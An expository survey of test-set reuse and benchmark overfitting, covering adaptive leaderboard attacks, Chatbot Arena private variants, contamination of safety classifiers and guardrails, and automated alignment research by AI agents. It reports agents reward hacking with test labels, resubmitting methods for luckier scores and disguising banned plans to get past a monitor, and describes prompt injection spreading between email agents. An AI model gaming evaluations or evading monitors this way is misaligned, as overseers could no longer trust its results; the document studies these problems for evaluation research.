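A random classifier's score has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Those that happen to land above one half average about 0.5 + 0.4/√n, so each survivor is right slightly more than half the time on any given test question. About k/2 of them survive. On each question, they cast on average 0.2k/√n more correct votes than half, while the number of correct votes has a standard deviation of about 0.35√k. Dividing the first by the second shows how reliably the majority is right:

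accuracy of the vote on the test set ≈ Φ( 0.56 × √(k/n) )

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. When k is much smaller than n, this is about 0.5 + 0.22√(k/n). The table compares the vote with the best single classifier on a test of 1,000 questions.

| Random classifiers submitted | Best single score | Majority vote of those above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
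| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

Every one of these classifiers and votes would score 50% on new questions. The bias of the best single score barely grows with k, at a rate of √(log k / n). The bias of the vote grows much faster, at first as √(k/n), and levels off only as its test score approaches 100%, which is 50 points too high.

The difference comes from the number of final models the developer could have ended up with. She has k possible results if she picks one classifier from a list of k, but 2^k if she keeps or discards each classifier according to its score, and the test data determine which combination she uses. Replacing k by 2^k in the earlier formula turns log k into log 2^k, which is about 0.69k. Each score reveals only a little about the hidden answers, but the vote combines the information from all of them.

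The attack shows how bad reuse can get, but hardly anyone builds a model this way on purpose, and ordinary tuning is usually much milder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 Kaggle competitions, where participants could repeatedly test their models against a public holdout. A separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings revealed little sign of substantial overfitting. This is probably because competing models make many of the same mistakes and because participants were mostly looking for real improvements. Researchers have also checked older benchmarks by rebuilding them with new items.

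Hardt takes a similar starting point in his book on benchmarks. He describes complaints about their shortcomings as a tradition among machine-learning researchers, and asks why benchmarks have still worked. But he also writes that they now face a crisis. According to Prasad and colleagues, the book includes an attack of this kind that climbed a public leaderboard.

Evidence from human competitions may not carry over to automated tuning, where a program can test many versions on a small set of items. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied loops that repeatedly propose changes to a system, score them on a selection set and keep those that pass. After 19 rounds, the gain on the selection set exceeded the gain on 300 held-out items by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the selection set had 16 items, 6.1 points when it had 64 and 1.8 when it had 256. A statistical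 correction that shrank each measured gain removed most of this average bias without extra testing, but it was unreliable in individual experimental settings. For one acceptance rule with 16 items, the remaining bias ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across settings.

The coin-flip task of Prasad and colleagues directly tested whether AI agents would manufacture such a gain. The smallest version had only 20 rows in its public test set. The best of 20 random sets of guesses for 20 coin flips averages about 70% correct, so an agent could get an impressive score without any skill. The judges found reward hacking in only 16.3% of runs on this task, far fewer than on the other two. But they did not count an agent that had looked at the test labels unless its submitted solution relied on them or performed much better on the public set than on the hidden one. Agents often used the labels to compare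 candidate models or search for combinations. The low rate therefore reflects what they submitted more than how carefully they treated the test set.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The Bradley-Terry statistical model converts the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. A language model that leads another by 100 points on this scale wins about 64% of contests between them.

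Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited the leaderboard using data from two million votes. They found that some companies could test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the one they preferred. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

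In one paper, researchers argue that publishing the best of many scores breaks the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that each score is an unbiased sample of a model's strength. They used a simulation to estimate how much a provider gains, but the paper gives two very different figures, about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

They also tested the effect on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a provider could gain several places by submitting the same model twice and withdrawing the lower score. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error,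 so it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

The leaderboard's operators, now called Arena, replied that the bias is small and temporary. They simulated 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each and found that choosing the best raised the score by about 11 points. A rough calculation supports this order of magnitude. After 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 would average 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the excess would be about 25 points.

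In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators add that the simulation by Singh and colleagues mixes two effects. Variants may score differently because users prefer some of them, or because of chance. The operators consider the first effect harmless, since a benchmark should help a provider find its best model. They say the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation Singh and colleagues assumed.

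The arithmetic largely supports the operators on this point. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only six points, the variants must really differ. The winner would then keep about 47 of its 50 points on fresh votes, and only about three would be selection bias. Most of the gain would come from being able to test many variants, which may still be unfair to competitors who tested only one.

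A real gain on the leaderboard also may not carry over to other tasks. Each private variant gives its provider more prompts from Arena users to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they saw little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result does not measure what would happen with human voters. The result is still a clear example of training and test data coming from one narrow source.

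Arena also argues that fresh votes remove the selection bias, because they play no part in choosing the winner. But if the score combines old and new votes, the bias shrinks only gradually. Arena proposed labeling models chosen from more than ten variants "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 fresh votes. A variant chosen after 3,000 votes would still have 60% of its original bias at that point. Ignoring all votes from before the choice would remove the bias at once.

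LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 allows every provider to test multiple variants, subject to capacity, and treats a model's score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes after release. LMArena shares the results for unreleased variants only with the provider. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish all scores permanently and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. The programmer Simon Willison had complained that Arena's first public responses didn't address the hidden scores, which he thought would show how good companies are at building useful models. Without those scores, or at least the number of variants, a reader can't tell whether a new top model is the best of two variants or of 27, and so can't correct its score for the selection.

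## How does overlap distort tests of safety classifiers and defences?

A safety classifier, or guardrail, labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A defence changes a model so that it complies with fewer harmful requests. Developers test both on collections of harmful prompts, and some of the most popular collections have no validation set. A developer who has to set a threshold or choose between versions may then have only the test set to tune on.

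### Settings tuned on the benchmark

DirectHarm and HexPhi are two collections of this kind. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) say that tuning directly on these collections is standard practice and that all the relevant earlier work did so, including the four methods they compare with their own.

SafeMERGE repairs a side effect of fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished model on a special task. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of DirectHarm prompts, compared with 11.3% before. SafeMERGE goes through the model layer by layer and measures how well each layer's change agrees with a direction associated with safe behaviour. If the agreement is below a threshold τ, it replaces the change with a mixture:

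new change = α × (change from fine-tuning) + (1 − α) × (change in a safety-trained reference model)

This brought the unsafe share down to 8.8%.

Djuhera and colleagues made at least three choices using test scores. They plotted the DirectHarm and GSM8K scores for a range of thresholds and picked the threshold that best balanced the two, which was 0.65 for Qwen-2, 0.7 for Llama-2 and 0.75 for Llama-3.1. They chose the weight α from the same two scores. They also trained reference models on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 safety examples and kept the safest, judging by DirectHarm and HexPhi. For Llama-3.1, the two best reference models differed by only 0.1 percentage points on each benchmark. For Qwen-2, different reference models scored best on the two benchmarks.

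The resulting bias is probably small. The threshold and the weight are single numbers, and neighbouring thresholds select mostly the same layers, so their scores are correlated. On a benchmark of 400 prompts, an unsafe share of 9% has a standard error of 1.4 points. If a developer picks the best of ten equally good settings whose errors correlate at 0.8, the reported share will be about one point too low, which can't explain a drop from 28.3% to 8.8%.

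Overlap could explain some of SafeMERGE's smaller leads over rival methods. When Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on medical questions, SafeMERGE scored 6.8% on HexPhi and the best rival scored 7.1%. They tuned the rivals on the same benchmarks, which cancels part of the bias. But it cancels fully only if every method benefits equally from tuning, and the methods differ in how much there is to tune. SafeInstruct, one of the rivals, had four versions to choose from, while SafeMERGE had a threshold, a weight, a reference model and a merging formula.

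Djuhera and colleagues tried to rule out overfitting by tuning on 20% of the data and testing on the other 80%, but only for one model and one task, Llama-3.1 on GSM8K. The best threshold was about 0.7. They call this identical to their default, although their plot for the same model and task shows the best value at 0.75. They describe the held-out scores as statistically consistent with the main results but give no numbers.

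This check was unlikely to find a bias of the expected size. A fifth of 400 prompts is 80, and an unsafe share of 9% has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points on 80 prompts and 1.6 points on the remaining 320. A score that was one point too low would therefore still look statistically consistent.

Djuhera and colleagues provide better support in another experiment, in which they reused the thresholds on models they had fine-tuned on three sets of telecommunications questions. SafeMERGE had the lowest share of unsafe responses of the five defences in every comparison, so the thresholds evidently don't depend on one fine-tuning task. But the harmful prompts again came from DirectHarm and HexPhi, so the experiment doesn't show how well the thresholds work on other harmful prompts.

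The practice is still risky in general. SafeMERGE is a favourable case because it has a few smooth settings and an effect of nearly 20 points. A developer who rewrites a safety prompt after reading each failure has far more ways to fit the same 400 prompts, and selection alone could produce a two- or three-point improvement. Djuhera and colleagues advise future benchmark makers to include validation splits.

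### Test prompts in the training data

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) found several kinds of overlap in a single project and quantified most of them. Baszta is a small Polish-language classifier from the company Billennium that flags text in one or more of five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm.

They score the classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that belong to the category) and recall (the share of the category's texts that are flagged). F1 is high only when both are high. Macro F1 averages the five categories' F1 scores equally, while micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common categories dominate it.

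Before reporting results on public benchmarks, Górski and colleagues searched their training data for the benchmark texts. The 26,248 training texts contained 899 of the 900 test items in PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark, and 765 of the 900 items in its adversarial version. The team had deliberately added both test sets as ordinary training sources, and noticed the overlap only when they ran the search. They point out that PL-Guard's careful annotation made it attractive both as a benchmark and as training material.

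On PL-Guard, Baszta detected unsafe text with an F1 of 0.997 and flagged only 1.0% of safe texts. Its scores did not fall on the adversarial version, but it had seen most of the adversarial items in training. A buyer who didn't know this would probably have taken the scores as strong evidence of robustness. Górski and colleagues excluded the benchmark from their claims.

Nobody knows how Baszta would have scored on PL-Guard without the leak, since finding out would require retraining it without the leaked texts. On PolyGuard-PL, a translated benchmark with no exact copies in the training data, it detected harmful prompts with an F1 of 0.562 and wrongly flagged 35.7% of the harmless ones. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty and label quality, so the gap between 0.997 on PL-Guard and 0.562 on PolyGuard-PL doesn't measure the effect of the leak.

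### Thresholds fitted to one kind of text

The main benchmark for Baszta was Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful Polish prompts. None of the prompts appeared word for word in the training data, but Górski and colleagues used them repeatedly for tuning.

Baszta gives each category a probability and flags the text if any probability exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. An early version had a macro F1 of 0.178 on Gadzi Język at that threshold. Its probabilities were much too low for this style of prompt, averaging 0.19 for crime on the prompts that concerned crime, compared with 0.83 on the validation data. Two standard corrections, fitted on validation data, raised macro F1 to about 0.22. When Górski and colleagues instead fitted a threshold for each category on all 520 test prompts, the same model scored 0.603.

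Tuning five thresholds on the test data can fit them to the benchmark's mix of categories, even though five thresholds are too few to encode 520 individual prompts. Of the 520 prompts, 505 concern crime, so a classifier that flags every prompt as crime gets a crime F1 of 0.985. The early version got exactly that score because its thresholds had been fitted to test data that was almost all about crime.

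Górski and colleagues removed the most obvious leak for the final version by fitting the thresholds and a rescaling of the probabilities on 172 of the 520 prompts, then scoring the model on the other 348. Macro F1 was 0.699, compared with 0.707 when they fitted the thresholds on all 520. Fitting on the tested prompts seems to have raised the score very little, although the 95% interval for the 0.699 runs from 0.493 to 0.797. Both parts came from the same collection, so the thresholds could still be fitted to its particular mix of prompts.

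The cost appeared when they ran the classifier on safe text, which Gadzi Język does not contain. They fitted the thresholds again on half of a mixed validation set, where more than a third of the texts were safe, and tested both sets of thresholds on the other half:

| Thresholds fitted on | Macro F1, Gadzi Język | Macro F1, mixed set | Safe texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadzi Język | 0.700 | 0.742 | 100% |
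| Mixed validation set | 0.496 | 0.952 | 5.5% |

With the first set of thresholds, the classifier would block every message. A train-test split of Gadzi Język couldn't reveal this, because neither part had any safe texts. The figures for the mixed set still make the classifier look somewhat better than it is, because the set came from the same sources as the training data and 4.7% of its distinct texts also appeared there.

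Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a similar failure in DonkeyRail, a guardrail for agents that answer email. It raises an alert when a reply is too similar to the messages the agent has retrieved. Xiao set the threshold using 192 legitimate replies, so that at most three could cause an alert, and none did. Xiao then tested it on 192 legitimate replies to requests with new wording and records in a new format. The threshold caused 15 false alerts for replies written by one model and 69 for those written by another.

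In an earlier experiment, where the calibration and test replies came from the same request templates, the calibrated threshold caused no false alerts in the test. The contrast shows how a threshold can pass a test on separate replies and then fail on requests with different wording. However, the two experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate how much shared templates conceal. The stricter threshold also detected only one of the 19 replies it was meant to catch, whereas the default threshold had detected 11.

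### A tuned model against an untuned one

Górski and colleagues first compared Baszta's macro F1 of 0.699 with a published 0.619 for Sójka, an open Polish classifier of about the same size. But Sójka's score was measured at its default threshold of 0.5, while they had fitted Baszta's thresholds to prompts from the benchmark.

Górski and colleagues repeated the comparison, fitting thresholds for both models on the same 187 prompts and scoring both on the other 333. Baszta scored 0.712 and Sójka 0.782, so Baszta's original lead of 0.080 became a deficit of 0.070. They conclude that the original lead was an artefact of the thresholds.

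The new result doesn't show that Sójka is better either, because the 95% interval for the difference, −0.263 to +0.046, includes zero. Only four of the 520 prompts are vulgar, yet vulgarity counts for a fifth of macro F1. If three of them fall in the test part, a model that misses one and raises no false alarms has an F1 of 0.8 in that category instead of 1.0, which lowers its macro F1 by 0.04.

Baszta kept a small lead in micro F1, 0.929 against 0.903, which is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.011). But a classifier that flags every prompt as crime and nothing else scores 0.910 on the same 333 prompts, so micro F1 on this benchmark barely measures skill. Górski and colleagues also tested five configurations against Sójka, and correcting for this would raise the p-value to about 0.055.

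Even when thresholds are set on separate prompts, the choice of model can still be tuned to the test data. Górski and colleagues chose Baszta's base model and final version partly by their scores on Gadzi Język, and they acknowledge that an unbiased estimate would need another benchmark that they had never used. One of their experiments shows why. Averaging two versions of Baszta increased the lead over Sójka in micro F1 on Gadzi Język, but the averaged model did no better than the single model on three of four outside benchmarks. On the fourth, PolyGuard-PL, its F1 was lower, at 0.517 compared with 0.562.

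Baszta and Sójka each had the higher F1 on two of those four benchmarks, although Sójka wrongly flagged 66% of the harmless items on one of its two. Before testing, Górski and colleagues removed every text that also appeared in their training data, including 149 of the 1,000 items in one benchmark and 461 of the 24,000 in another. They set both models' thresholds on the mixed validation set and changed nothing afterwards.

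Training data can also overlap with a benchmark in style. Górski and colleagues noticed that prompts in Gadzi Język are mostly commands, such as "write how to", while most of their training texts were statements. They therefore added 1,294 synthetic texts in the benchmark's style to the training data. The search for exact copies could not detect this similarity, and they advise readers to keep it in mind when interpreting any Gadzi Język score.

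They credit the synthetic crime prompts with raising the crime F1 from 0.675 to 0.985. But a classifier that flagged everything would again score 0.985, so this is poor evidence that the model learned to recognize crime. Their ablation is more informative. When they removed all the synthetic texts and retrained the model, macro F1 fell from 0.633 to 0.472. Some of the benefit may carry over to other tests. On PolyGuard-PL, Baszta's F1 was 1.9 points lower for prompts with a role-play or fictional framing than for plain ones, while Sójka's was 8.7 points lower. The 95% interval for the difference between these two drops just includes zero.

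### Public prompts and new prompts

Outside testers usually can't search a company's training data, as Górski and colleagues could search their own, so they have to infer contamination from the scores. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten public safety classifiers on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from published collections and 145 new. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young concludes that contaminated training data may make benchmark results misleading.

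Part of the gap arises simply because safe prompts make up a smaller share of the new set, ten of 145 compared with 500 of 1,300 in the public set. A classifier that calls nearly everything safe will therefore score much lower on the new set, even if it recognizes harmful prompts equally well in both. Young's counts by source add up to 100 more safe prompts than these figures, but his published accuracies match a total of 510 safe and 935 harmful prompts.

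His published totals are detailed enough to separate the harmful prompts from the safe ones, and the last two columns of the table show the results for eight of the models. The results are ranges because he does not report how many of the ten safe new prompts each model got right.

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
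| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

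The drop for Qwen3Guard-8B is as large as before. It caught about nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the new ones. The 26-point gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B almost disappears, because that model caught only slightly more than one in five harmful prompts in both sets. Young's statement that all the models did substantially worse on unseen prompts is therefore too strong if it refers to recognizing harm.

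He also recommends judging classifiers mainly by how small this gap is, and ranks Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B best by that measure. That model caught about half of the harmful prompts and misjudged about a third of the safe ones. A classifier that guessed at random would have no gap, so a small gap matters little unless the model also does well on new prompts.

Contamination is only one possible explanation for the drop for Qwen3Guard-8B. The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. Most prompts in JailbreakBench, one of the published collections, ask openly for something harmful, but Young wrote many of the new ones as business or research requests that look legitimate. In one, a supposed employee of a supplier asks how to get access to the supplier database. People could reasonably disagree about whether a classifier should block that, although Young reports very high agreement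 among the annotators. He acknowledges that he may have favoured styles of attack that he expected to succeed.

The kind of prompt matters even among public prompts. Across all ten models, the error rate was between 9% and 28% for the JailbreakBench categories, but 57% and 55% for two other public collections of jailbreaks. For the five main groups of new prompts, it was between 77% and 97%. Whether prompts were public can't explain the gap of at least 27 points between the JailbreakBench categories and the other two public collections, though the models' developers may have trained on some collections more than on others.

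Young says he can't prove contamination, and that the gap could also reflect a different mix of prompts, overfitting to the style of published prompts, or real differences in ability. To separate these explanations, a tester would need new prompts that match the public ones in kind and difficulty. The cause matters less to a buyer, because if attackers write like Young, Qwen3Guard-8B will miss most of their prompts whether or not Alibaba trained it on the benchmarks.

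### Overlap through labels

A test's labels can carry information from tuning into the final score even when every prompt is new. Developers often use a grader, a model that reads each response and labels it as harmful or not. They check the grader by comparing its labels with those people give.

Suppose a developer has 100 responses with human labels. She writes 20 versions of a grader's instructions, keeps the version that agrees with the labels most often, and reports its agreement as proof that the grader works. If every version truly agrees with people 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the best will agree on about 92 of the 100. She used the same labels to choose the grader and to validate it, so the 92% is too high, as the best of many noisy scores usually is.

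The error then affects every safety test that uses the grader. Suppose the developer believes the grader catches 90% of harmful responses, but it really catches 70% and never raises a false alarm. A model with a true attack success rate of 10% will appear to have a rate of 7%. When the developer corrects for the 10% of harmful responses she thinks the grader misses, she gets 7.8%.

Tuning a defence against a grader creates a related problem, because the version that scores best may do so partly because the grader misses its harmful responses. Djuhera and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 both to tune SafeMERGE and to produce the final scores. They then rescored the defences with a second grader, ShieldGemma-9B. The shares of SafeMERGE's responses judged unsafe fell by between 0.2 and 0.7 points, and those of the rival defences changed by similar amounts. If the tuning had exploited errors specific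 to Llama Guard, SafeMERGE should have looked worse under the second grader. The check can't reveal errors that both graders make, and it used the same prompts.

A benchmark's labels can also favour a classifier that learned the same definitions of harm. On PolyGuard-PL, HerBERT-PL-Guard scored highest, with an F1 of 0.816 against Baszta's 0.562. Górski and colleagues note that PolyGuard's labels had been automatically converted to Llama Guard's categories, the same categories HerBERT-PL-Guard was trained on. They think this explains part of the gap, but they couldn't check whether HerBERT-PL-Guard's training data also contained the test prompts.

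Label overlap is most direct when the same surface feature produces both the labels and the detector's score. DonkeyRail is meant to detect replies that pass a prompt injection on to the next agent. The code that generated its data treated a fixed role-play phrase as a sign of infection, and the labels in the stored test set of 2,995 replies match that phrase check exactly. DonkeyRail scores a reply by how much of its wording matches the retrieved messages. Both the labels and the score therefore depend on copied text, and DonkeyRail's AUROC on these labels was 0.998.

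Xiao tested whether the detector recognizes the behaviour itself. He gave an email agent a message with a harmless hidden procedure, which told it to add seven to a ticket number and include the procedure in its reply. The reply went to a second agent, and the second agent's reply to a third, each with a new ticket number. He counted the first reply as infectious if both later agents did the sum correctly for their own tickets, which they could not do by copying an earlier answer.

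In the main experiment, one of the two models produced 19 infectious replies in 72 attempts, and the other produced none. DonkeyRail missed eight of the 19 at its default threshold. It also flagged 70 of the first model's 192 legitimate replies, including all 30 in which the agent had correctly copied a text at the user's request. Over two experiments, the AUROC was 0.761 for telling infectious replies from failed attempts, but only 0.527, hardly better than chance, for telling them from legitimate replies. None of these replies contained the role-play phrase, so the old labelling rule would have labelled them all clean.

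The figures 0.998 and 0.761 come from different collections of replies, so the fall from one to the other does not measure the effect of the labels. Xiao acknowledges this and notes that measuring the effect would require both kinds of label on the same replies. He does prove that a perfect score on labels of this kind guarantees nothing about behaviour unless one also knows how the labels relate to behaviour.

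The main step of the proof is short. Suppose a detector's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the labelling rule calls a reply infected when its score is above one half. The detector then separates the labels perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Now suppose that the rule agrees with what the reply really does with probability a, whatever the score. A truly infectious reply has a score in the upper half with probability a, and a truly harmless one with probability 1 − a. If one of each is drawn at random, the infectious reply has the higher score in two ways:

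- It is in the upper half and the harmless one is in the lower half. The probability of this is a × a.
- Both are in the same half, with probability 2a(1 − a), and the infectious one happens to score higher, which it does half the time.

Adding the two gives

AUROC for behaviour = a² + a(1 − a) = a

If the rule is right 80% of the time, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.8 has a reported AUROC of 1. If the rule is no better than chance, the detector is useless, but its reported AUROC is still 1.

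Xiao calls this criterion contamination, a term from research on psychological and employment tests, and describes related cases in other fields. In medicine, incorporation bias arises when a study evaluating a diagnostic test uses that test's result to help decide who counts as ill. One study of language models that assess depression compared predictions from two interviews with the same people, the diagnostic interview that also determined the official score and an interview about the person's life history. Predictions from the diagnostic interview matched the official score better, but they did not match the patients' separate reports of their symptoms any better.

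## What happens when evaluations steer the alignment training they later judge?

Developers use alignment training to make a model behave as they intend, for example to answer honestly and to refuse dangerous requests. They usually measure how often the model misbehaves, change the training, and measure again, repeating this until they are satisfied or run out of time. They then report the last measurement. Even if the training data contains no test items, they have tuned the model on the test, because they used test scores to decide which changes to keep.

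Suppose she wants to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Her test has 200 questions, and before each one the user says something like "I think the answer is B". At first the model gives in 60% of the time, and after a dozen rounds of changes it gives in 20% of the time. The improvement of 40 points can have three parts:

reported gain = general gain + gain specific to this kind of test + luck

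She wants the general gain, but the model may also have learned to ignore sentences that begin "I think the answer is", which doesn't help when a user states a false belief as a fact. The luck comes from keeping the best of several noisy scores. New questions in the same format would remove the luck, but she needs a different kind of test to find out how much of the gain is specific to the format.

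### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran this loop on a large scale, with AI agents in place of human researchers. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where two of the three researchers are based. The study covered ten failures:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and hiding uncertainty
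- compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise
- prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- power seeking, social bias and privacy violations
- reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored

For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a small open model that showed it clearly and had five agents work on it for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks and the model's starting scores but never saw a test item. Before any training began, a monitoring model read the agent's code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

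The agents had three to five benchmarks to improve for each failure. The evaluator measured progress on each benchmark as the share of the distance to a perfect score:

share closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares. With shares of 50%, 50% and 4%, the geometric mean is 22%, compared with an ordinary average of 35%. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero, so an agent can't win by exploiting a weakness in a single test.

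### From hidden benchmark to validation set

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from the agents, which had to test the same kind of misbehaviour with different material. The hidden benchmark for prompt injection gave the model tools to use, which the optimised benchmarks did not. Other hidden benchmarks were closer to the optimised ones. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark came from the same collection of text adventure games as an optimised one, and for privacy it was the part of an optimised benchmark on European data protection law.

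For all ten failures, the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the training had made no difference on that benchmark, ten wins out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 times. Nobody used the hidden scores to choose these methods, so the result is free of selection bias.

Chen and colleagues then took the top three methods on a leaderboard and chose the one with the highest hidden score for further testing. They acknowledge that this turned the hidden benchmark into a validation set. The effect on the selected method's score is probably small. If three methods were equally good and their errors independent, picking the top scorer on 200 items would add about three points to a score near 50%.

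They also applied the selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the hidden benchmark persisted. This is good evidence that the methods don't depend on one particular model, but weaker evidence that they work beyond the benchmark, because the benchmark's items had already helped select them.

That left Petri, an open-source auditing tool, as the only measure that had not influenced any choice. In Petri, one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The conversations here lasted one, three or five turns. Models trained with the selected methods scored as safer than the untrained models for almost every type of failure and conversation length, at both model sizes.

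Petri is not completely independent of the benchmarks, because Chen and colleagues instructed the auditor to invent new scenarios that would draw out the behaviour the benchmarks measure. If the benchmarks define deception too narrowly, the audits probably do as well.

For two of the failures, they also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, 100 times each:

| Rank on the optimised benchmarks | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
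|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked method for deception improved somewhat on every optimised benchmark but behaved worse than the untrained model in the audits. Between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard, methods with better benchmark scores also behaved much more safely. Above the middle, better scores came with little further improvement in behaviour, and for deception the winner and the middle method were indistinguishable in the audits.

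Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may be able to produce only limited general improvement, the small models may have reached their limit, or progress may continue too slowly for four methods to show it. Selection could also contribute, because the top scores on a leaderboard contain the most luck and probably the most benchmark-specific gains.

Developers who choose a method by benchmark score alone can also pick the worse one or miss a much safer one. Chen and colleagues repeated the method search for two failures, sycophancy and power seeking, but allowed only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. For sycophancy, the new winner had a higher benchmark score than the original winner, but it did worse in the audits and was barely safer than the untrained model. For power seeking, the two winners had similar benchmark scores, but the new one was far safer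 in the audits.

### Optimising a single benchmark

When Chen and colleagues had a team optimise only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score there. The same method closed 2.0% of the distance on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model became worse. Their claim that an agent cannot overfit a benchmark because it never sees the test examples is therefore too strong.

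Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Each of three teams of eight agents optimised for a different benchmark, and together the teams trained and scored 453 methods. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the distance on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. They then tested each team's winner on three benchmarks it had not been optimised for. The average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams, on a scale from 0 to 1.

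No test items leaked in any of these runs. From the scores alone, the agents arrived at methods that worked on one benchmark and hardly anywhere else. A larger version of the same benchmark would probably not have exposed the problem, because luck alone can't explain gains of this size.

The easiest way to improve on a jailbreak benchmark alone is to refuse everything. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the distance, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, below the required minimum of 58%.

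Optimising several benchmarks at once is therefore a safeguard, as results from the hidden benchmarks and the audits confirm. But Chen and colleagues note that it's hard to predict how well the gains from a given benchmark will carry over before running the experiment. A developer who has only one test for a failure can't tell from her score on it how well her gains carry over.

### Luck, limits and cheating

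The winning score for each failure was the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues point out that this makes it too high on average. The bias matters most in their comparison with people. They paid 28 safety researchers to propose training methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best agent method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had one attempt per idea and never saw a score, while the agents could repeatedly adjust their methods to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

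The search also let the model's other abilities decline within the limits meant to protect them. A method failed the capability check only if its 95% confidence interval on a test lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that requires a drop of about 11 to 13 points. On IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, the reported method scored lower than the untrained model for all ten failures, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

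After the runs, another monitoring model searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating. It led to 39 confirmed cases, or 2.4%, which Chen and colleagues excluded. Some cases fall into more than one category:

- In 26 cases, the agent submitted an unchanged method again in the hope of a luckier score.
- In ten, it built training data that copied the format of a benchmark and tried to get this past the monitor.
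- In eight, it disguised a banned plan to mislead the reviewer.

None of the 39 became the reported method. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well.

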